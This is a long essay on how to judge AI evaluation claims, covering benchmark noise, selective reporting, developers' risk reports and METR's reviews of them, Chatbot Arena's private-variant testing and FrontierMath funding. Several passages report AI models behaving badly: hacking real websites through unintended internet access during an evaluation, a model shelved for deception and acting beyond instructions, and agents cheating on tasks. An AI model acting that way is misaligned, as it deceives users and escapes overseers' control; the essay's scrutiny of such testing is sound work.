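The run-to-run deviation differs from the sampling error of the questions, which at 70% correct is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 points. With one attempt per question, the 2-point figure already includes the run-to-run variation, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In the invented benchmark, 1.5 points come from the runs and 1.4 from the choice of questions, and their squares add (1.5² + 1.4² ≈ 2.05²). Averaging many runs removes the 1.5 points but leaves the 1.4. Publishing the best of five runs takes advantage of only the 1.5 points, because every run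 uses the same questions.

Error bars based only on repeated runs are therefore too narrow for a claim about general ability. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for agents. Its published error bars separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but all 16 pairs overlapped once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is often about the same as that of a single score. The rival's 4-point lead in the invented benchmark is thus about the smallest that 500 questions could distinguish from chance. Many reports give no error bars. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers that use AI graders to compare systems and found that fewer than half reported any uncertainty.

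### How much a favourable report should count

A reader who has traced these choices still has to decide how much to believe the claim. The earlier comparison of an even-handed tester and a leaning one used the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing a report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a company claims that its new model is better than its old one. Its test detects a real improvement 80% of the time (its power) and finds an improvement 5% of the time when there is none (its false-positive rate). If the company ran one test and would have published any result, a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The reader multiplies the prior odds by this number, so someone who gave the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 4 to 1, or 80%.

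Now suppose the company ran ten independent tests and would have reported only a success. At least one success is almost certain if the claim is true (1 − 0.2^10), and has a 40% chance if it is false (1 − 0.95^10). The ratio falls to about 2.5, so the same reader's confidence in the claim should rise only from 20% to 38%. A complete list of the tests the company ran can therefore be more informative than another favourable score.

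These calculations follow *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which also models bias. Ioannidis supposes that some share of the analyses that should have found nothing end up as positive findings anyway, and argues that financial interests and prejudice can increase that share. If the share is 30%, the ratio for a single test falls from 16 to (0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 2.6. A moderate bias in one published test can therefore reduce its credibility as much as nine hidden tests would.

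Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are common but object that the model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. The ratio of 16 is the same for every statistically significant result, whether it barely passed the threshold or passed it by a wide margin. A 20-point improvement on 500 questions would be far stronger evidence than that ratio implies, and ten hidden tests could not plausibly produce it by luck. They could easily produce a 3-point improvement by luck, so the correction for selective reporting matters most for small gains.

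### Findings against interest

The same ratio shows that a finding against the developer's interest gets its extra weight from checking, not from reluctance to publish. Suppose a developer tests its model for a serious flaw, again with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If it published only 30% of its bad results, regardless of whether they were correct, the ratio would still be 16, because the 30% would apply equally to true and false alarms. But a company that dislikes a result has a reason to look for mistakes in it, and will drop a larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones. If it publishes 30% of the true alarms but only 10% of the false ones, the ratio rises to (0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10), or 48.

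A result counts as a finding against interest only if releasing it harms the publisher. Bad news about an old model may help sell its replacement, and a report of dangerous abilities may advertise how powerful a system is. A company may also admit a small fault to make its larger claims more believable, or disclose something that a journalist was about to publish. In these cases, the publisher has little reason to search for an error before releasing the result.

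Two of the papers on measurement error are borderline cases of findings against interest. Wang works at Meta and points out that many comparisons in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models fall within the margin of error. That is unwelcome to an employer, but Llama 3 was more than a year old by then. Messing analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, and found that differences among AI graders accounted for most of the uncertainty in a sample of its results. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work, so this looks like a finding against interest. However, the paper's main advice is to average several graders, and the first version of AILuminate already used a panel of them. Outsiders can check the calculations behind both findings, which is a better reason to accept them than who employed the researchers.

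### A checklist

If a report doesn't answer one of these questions, a cautious reader can assume the answer that favors the evaluator's interests and check whether the conclusion still holds.

1. Which version, tier and effort level did the evaluator test, and can ordinary users get the same?
2. Who wrote the prompts and chose the tools, and did every system receive the same care?
3. How many attempts did each question allow, and what rule combined them?
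4. How many questions count towards the score, and did the evaluator drop any after seeing the results?
5. Who or what graded the answers, and do human experts agree with the grades?
6. Did the same tester run the comparison system under the same rules?
7. How many other runs, tests or model variants did the evaluator try, and does a plan dated before the results confirm the number?
8. Would the evaluator have published the opposite result, and what would that have cost?

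## Checking a developer's tests of its own models

A developer can run tests that nobody else can. It has versions of a model from before safeguards were added, records of how the model behaved in training, and logs of its own staff working with it. It can also spend weeks on elicitation. Some of its models never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic meant to keep a system it calls Model 2 for internal use. Only Anthropic could have tested how well Model 2 can substitute for the company's own researchers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on that test, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

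A developer benefits when its model scores high on ability and low on danger. Both scores appear in the same system card, and they often concern the same skill. For example, customers will pay for a model that can do a software engineer's job, but that skill could also let the model help build its successors faster, which Anthropic treats as a possible route to catastrophe.

A developer can make a model look both capable and safe by varying the effort it puts into each test. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task on 30% of attempts. Given five attempts, it will succeed at least once 83% of the time. The developer could report 83% in the chapter on abilities and 30% in the chapter on risks, and both figures would be accurate. A reader can catch this by comparing the tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort in the two chapters. The risk tests should get at least as much effort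 as the others, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying.

### Changing set-ups on a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model edits the project's code, and a program then runs tests to check whether the edit works. This leaves little room for lenient grading, but each developer chooses the rest of the set-up. The table gives the set-ups that three developers reported up to the spring of 2026.

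| Model | Reported set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 tasks; tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | All 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
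| o3-mini and later models (OpenAI) | 477 tasks; average of 4 trials where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Few details |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently all 500 tasks; the version open to outside programmers; tools for running commands, handling files and submitting answers; average of 10 trials |

The number of trials matters least. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the building-regulations example, the average of 5 trials has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points and the average of 25 has one of 0.3. Averaging more trials doesn't push the score up or down.

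Leaving out tasks can shift a score, but a reader can calculate by how much at most. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks from a 500-task benchmark has solved 334. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them, so a two-point lead over a rival tested on the full set could disappear. With 489 tasks, the range is narrower, from 68.4% to 70.6%.

No similar calculation can correct for a change in tools or reasoning. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and Opus 4.6 with it on, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the setting rather than a better model. Among the SWE-bench scores in Opus 4.6's system card, only those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from matching set-ups.

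Companies can have good reasons for these changes. A developer may train a model to work with particular tools, and a test without them would understate the performance customers get. In the rush before a launch, staff may also report an average of five trials after a server fault spoils three of the ten they planned. That does no harm if they choose the five without looking at the scores. If they kept the five highest of ten valid trials, the average would rise by about 1.1 points, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer could remove much of the doubt by running its previous model again in the new set-up and publishing both results.

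### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3 with a chart of scores on that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The chart put two Grok 3 models above OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that xAI used a majority vote over 64 attempts for its own models but showed only a single-attempt score for OpenAI's. With one attempt each, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high.

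Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another, so they did not favour OpenAI over a competitor. But OpenAI had also changed how it reported AIME results from model to model. It used a vote over 64 attempts for o1 and over 8 for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and given the model tools.

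The people who objected to xAI's chart worked for the company ranked lower in it. Their stake hardly mattered, because readers could compare the single-attempt scores themselves.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Disputes about risk are harder to settle, because much of the evidence stays inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Its reasons were that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research would probably be among the first fields where such a danger appeared.

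METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

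Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "no", and Anthropic contacted them. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR read summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. However, one of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a "no".

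Following up only on the alarming answers can bias a survey even if the conversations are neutral. Suppose two employees misread the question and answer too high, while two others misread it and answer too low. Contacting only those with high answers corrects the first two mistakes but leaves the two that make the model look safer. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

METR also thought the wording might steer people's answers, because the label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and an option for a chance below 1%. It also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, since programmers in its earlier trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The trial is a good reason to distrust the survey, but it does not show which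 way the answers were wrong. The programmers overrated AI, whereas the report would be too reassuring only if Anthropic's staff had underrated it.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated. But progress could become much faster, and METR considered that enough to bring about the dangers Anthropic had described.

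METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months in public use without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. METR had reasoned similarly in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might commit sabotage. It accepted the report's conclusion but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A model like Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use, will not build up a similar public record.

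Anthropic responded to the February review by preparing a correction. METR expected the company to make clear that one employee had never answered directly, so METR wrote an updated review without that criticism and published both versions. Both include the objections to the survey's answer options, size and framing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that the company's best task-based tests of automated research were by then no longer very informative, and that the "low" risk rating was held with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The public version of the *Risk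 Report* said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The number two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' abilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's own contribution explains the increase, rather than, say, more computers.

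The private version of the report, which Anthropic gave to METR, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

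The public wording is consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. If the estimate is 1.97, and errors are equally likely in either direction and typically about 0.2, the chance that the true factor is above two is 44%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a good description. The threshold also covers what the company *expects*, and a company that estimates it is just below two while its models keep improving has some reason to expect to pass it.

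In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after Anthropic's report came out and almost four months after the date the report covered. The threshold is much less useful as an early warning if outsiders learn that late that models may have crossed it.

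The two METR reviews found different faults. In February the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion, and in August the public summary made firmer claims than the private evidence supported. Outsiders could have spotted some of the February problems from the public text, since Anthropic had disclosed the survey and the follow-ups in Opus 4.6's system card, but they would have needed the private version to spot the August problem.

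Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave part of the company's reply. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of the conclusions in METR's separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much difference AI was making. He accepted that removing evidence had made METR's work harder to check, but defended the removals on commercial grounds.

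Anthropic's position on the threshold also changed. Around the time METR published, the company stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Some of the change since August may reflect real progress. The audiences also differ, since fast progress may appeal to people deciding whether to buy shares but is bad news in a risk report. Comparing what a company tells each audience about the same ability is an easy way to check both documents.

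The August report also contains evidence in Anthropic's favour. Axios reported that the company raised its estimate of another risk, that its models would cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also had a Claude model review that part of the report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's review noted its own conflict of interest, called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an especially informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, but readers at least learned from this review that the incident existed.

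Even an honest developer cannot report what its own tests and monitoring have missed. Thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming, but doubts that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

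A company may also control which reviews readers see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during its check. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's February review. A company can use a veto to hide an unfavorable review, just as it can hide an unfavorable test result, but METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

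### A model that failed its maker's tests

Internal tests sometimes stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

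OpenAI gave up a model that was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The result therefore went against the company's interest, although OpenAI lost less by waiting than it might have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Customers also dislike an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the decision made sense for both safety and sales. A model that was dangerous in a way customers never noticed would be a harder test of the company's process.

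OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so the case is weak evidence of whether the company would have disclosed it unprompted. Developers may never publish a system card for a model that fails its tests and isn't released, which would leave a public record made up mostly of passes.

One cancelled launch shows that a developer's safety tests can stop a release, but it reveals much less about how many unsafe models get through. Suppose a company's tests catch one unsafe model in five. If the company develops five unsafe models, the tests still have a 67% chance of catching at least one, and the public may hear about that one while the other four go on sale. To estimate the share of unsafe models that the tests catch, outsiders would need the results for every model the company considered releasing, along with the pass mark and the date the company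 set it.

They would also need to know what happened between the failure and the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November. If the developers fixed the cause of the deception, a pass on the same tests is good news. If they trained the new model on situations similar to the tests, it may have learned to behave well in those situations but still deceive in others. New tests, written by people who had no part in the training, could help show which happened.

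A company that cancels a model's launch may still use the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". A model that deceives its users could do damage if staff gave it access to the company's code, and outsiders could not test it.

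## Checking rankings that the ranked companies help to supply

Third parties often run public rankings of AI models, but they may still depend on the ranked companies for money, data or early access to models. The best-documented dispute about such a ranking concerns Chatbot Arena. Academics started it in 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, described the ranking as so influential that billions of dollars of investment depended on its scores.

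### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. If models A and B have ratings *R*A and *R*B, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A) ÷ 400))

A 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead means just under 52%. A lead as small as 11 points can still decide a model's rank. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model had only a 58% win rate against the model in twentieth place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place.

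Each rating also has a standard error because it comes from a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. To find out which companies were doing this, Singh, Nan and colleagues collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). On the main leaderboard, the answers attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google. Another 16 of Meta's appeared on a separate leaderboard for images. Such answers are sometimes wrong, so these counts are approximate.

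Only the company saw its private scores, so it could release the variant that did best and leave the other scores unpublished. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants made one model public, and that model ranked second.

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an "unstated policy" of offering this opportunity to a few favoured companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. The organisers, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, that large companies tested more because they built more, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the ranking, had indeed published the steps for testing an unreleased model. But a small lab reading the original rules could easily have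 missed the option to test several variants. LMArena promised to state that option explicitly in future, and a later version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes it.

The critique's lead authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking, and they disclosed this. LMArena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues, who had learned of private testing from Arena's organisers in late 2024, explain that Cohere had never done it before this period and that the private variants they list for Cohere were experiments for the study. The nine models show that Cohere had access, but LMArena's comparison leaves out Meta, which had 43 private models.

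### How far the best variant overshoots

If a company tests *N* equally good variants, their scores will differ by chance, so the highest will overshoot the true rating, as the best of five benchmark runs does. The average overshoot is about 1.5 standard errors for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
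| 1,000 | 11 points | +17 | +22 | +25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | +5 | +7 | +8 |

LMArena estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, slightly below the figure in the table. Messing estimated a boost of 45 points for the best of 27 variants with a median of 163 votes per model, but only about 10 points with 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the live ranking. Messing has accepted a job at Google DeepMind, whose models Arena ranks, but anyone can repeat the calculation using only the number of votes and variants.

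The critics' figures were much higher than LMArena's estimate of 11 points. Singh and colleagues write in one passage that testing 10 variants gains about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50. LMArena objected that their original simulation drew scores from a distribution whose spread they had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound if the variants are equally good. For 10 such variants to gain 100 points, the standard error would have to be 65 points, which implies fewer than 30 votes per variant. LMArena's estimate is much more realistic, although 11 points could still move a model up several places near the top.

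Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. The critics' argument does not depend on a larger gap, because a company that publishes the higher of two such scores gains from noise, and it gains more when it can choose from 27 scores.

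### Real differences, fresh votes and swapped models

Variants of a model are rarely equally good. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The winner will then score about 24 points above the average variant's true rating. About 17 of those points will reflect a better model, and the other 7 will be luck. LMArena similarly argued that private testing helps companies find their best models and that this benefits users.

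However, "best" here means the variant that Arena's voters like most. Willison observes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well. A company with 27 attempts is more likely than a competitor with one to find a style that suits the voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates on internal tests, their scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between.

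The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as people cast new votes. If a variant overshoots by 22 points after 1,000 votes, 1,000 new votes will reduce the overshoot to about 11 points, and 9,000 new votes will reduce it to about 2. LMArena was right that fresh votes remove the bias, but a company can advertise its rank on launch day, before many people have cast new votes. LMArena could avoid this delay by discarding the votes from before the release.

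Fresh votes cannot help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place Arena score that belonged to an experimental version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. With thousands of votes, luck in choosing among 27 variants would rarely explain so large a fall.

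Arena first replied to the critics that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison was disappointed, because a company can follow that rule and still use the scores to choose which variant to release. He asked for a note beside each leading model saying how many variants its maker had tested and how the unreleased ones had scored.

Leaderboards with fixed questions have a similar problem, but related variants tend to get the same questions right, so their scores vary together. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the scores are related. They also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different companies on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and only three were statistically significant, even before correcting for hidden variants. A one-place lead on that leaderboard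 was therefore usually weak evidence that one model was better than the other, whether or not anyone had tested variants in private.

### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected that the researchers had put the share for open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are not fully open source but have downloadable weights (the numbers that define a trained model). These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

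LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. That aim is reasonable, but the practice gives the leading companies more data they can use to stay ahead. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of match-ups, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

The data could be valuable because users repeat questions. About 7% of the questions that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data and compared their answers with those of a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena.

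| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's claim of a 112% gain comes from this experiment. LMArena replied that the result does not apply to the live ranking because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its results correlate very closely with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's data. The experiment is good evidence that such training can improve a test score without improving general knowledge. It does not show how many rating points a company would gain on Arena, or whether any company trained its models this way.

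### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena began to label some scores "preliminary". The label applies to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, until the model receives "enough" fresh votes. LMArena had originally promised a label only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, so the new rule is broader. But it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough, whereas the original plan required 2,000.

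The rules on swapped models are stricter. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of October 2026, requires a company that wants a public score before a model's full release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. It also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had largely stopped appearing while only 47 were officially listed. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let companies choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the test, but the October version omits this provision.

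The critics mainly demanded that Arena publish every private score and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Companies can still test multiple variants with no stated maximum, and Arena sends the results only to them. It also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. When a new model reaches the top, readers can't tell how many variants its maker tested.

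Even if private tests were banned, a company could publicly enter several near-identical models and advertise whichever did best. Hays and colleagues propose that companies rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, each of the models involved receives the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two identical copies, A and B, and ranks A higher. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, both receive 1052. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, both keep their scores. Either way, the company's top score is the one A earned, so the second copy brings almost no advantage.

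### FrontierMath and o3

A ranked company can also pay for the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%.

Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support only around the time of that announcement. It later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

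Mathematicians need to be paid to write such problems, and a company that builds models has a legitimate reason to want a hard test. But access to the answers creates a risk that funding alone does not, because a model trained on the solutions could score well by reproducing them. Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it could have used them to choose between versions of a model or to improve the tools around it, which would also raise the score.

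Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. This check is useful but imprecise, because the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 percentage points for a model that solves 25% of problems. The comparison could easily miss a modest advantage from seeing the answers.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test gave it about 10%. There were several innocent explanations for the gap between this result and the higher score OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better tools. It also said it had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, so the two tests involved different models. The December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's result, for o3 with less computing.

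The problems had changed too. Epoch AI used a newer set of 290, while OpenAI had apparently used an earlier set of 180. This could explain only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the newer set included all 180 older problems, o3 would have scored only 16% on them even if all 29 correct answers were to older problems. The rest of the gap must have come from the model, the computing, the tools or chance.

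The gap is also only weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, since memorised solutions would probably have helped the released model too. The more practical problem was that customers heard 25% in December, but the model they could buy in April scored about 10%.

### How commercial testers earn their money

Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analysis by the market-research firm Sacra, explains that the paid product relies on the same voters and methods as the public ranking. Sacra argues that this forces Arena to be neutral, because any suspicion of favouritism would reduce the value of what it sells. This discourages Arena from giving one customer a better score, but does less to discourage rules that suit all large customers, such as unlimited private testing.

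Design Arena, which ranks models on visual design, has a similar conflict. According to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, its main paying customers are the developers whose models it ranks, who buy data and analysis of their models' performance. Design Arena says it picks match-ups at random, hides the models' names and publishes their settings. These measures protect individual votes but do not determine which models it admits or how many variants a customer can try.

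Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests instead of collecting votes, sells research subscriptions and private benchmarking to businesses, including AI companies. A developer could use private benchmarking much as Meta used Arena, to compare variants before choosing one to release. Readers would need to know whether a company had bought such tests before its model appeared in the public ranking.

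Gray Swan, a security company, has conflicting stakes in the public tracker it launched in early December 2026, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, which gives Gray Swan a reason to favour OpenAI. Gray Swan also develops tools for attacking and protecting AI agents, so it may benefit if agents in general look dangerous. Neither stake shows that the results are wrong, and a modest bias could hardly produce the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. But GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is about three percentage points and could depend on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose.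 An outsider could test this by running both models on new scenarios written by someone independent of the companies involved.

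## Checking tests of a rival's model

A company can make a competitor's model look worse than it is without falsifying anything. It knows which prompts, tools and settings suit its own model and has little reason to search for the ones that suit the competitor's. It can also choose tasks on which its own model is strong, as sponsors of drug comparisons have chosen doses and outcomes that favored their own drugs.

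Weak elicitation can substantially lower a model's score. Machine Brief's *AI Model Scaffolds* describes an experiment in which the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 varied by up to 28 percentage points across three scaffolds within one level of a benchmark. METR has spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it measures, and few companies would do that for a competitor. Companies can also make mistakes when copying a rival's score into a chart. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an OpenAI launch post first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath, then changed it to 78%, and then to 83%. The first figure was the most favorable to Anthropic, so carelessness is at least as plausible an explanation as bias.

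Competitors can be very good critics. They employ people who build such systems, know how their own models failed, and want to find faults. Cohere's criticism of Arena came from researchers who had both a motive and models of their own to submit. How far to trust a rival depends on the kind of claim it makes. If it publishes a conversation in which a model explained how to make a weapon, the fault is real even if the rival hoped to find it, because poor elicitation can't easily create an ability the model lacks. A report that a model *cannot* solve some class of problems is less reliable, because the rival's prompts may have failed to bring out the ability.

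### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

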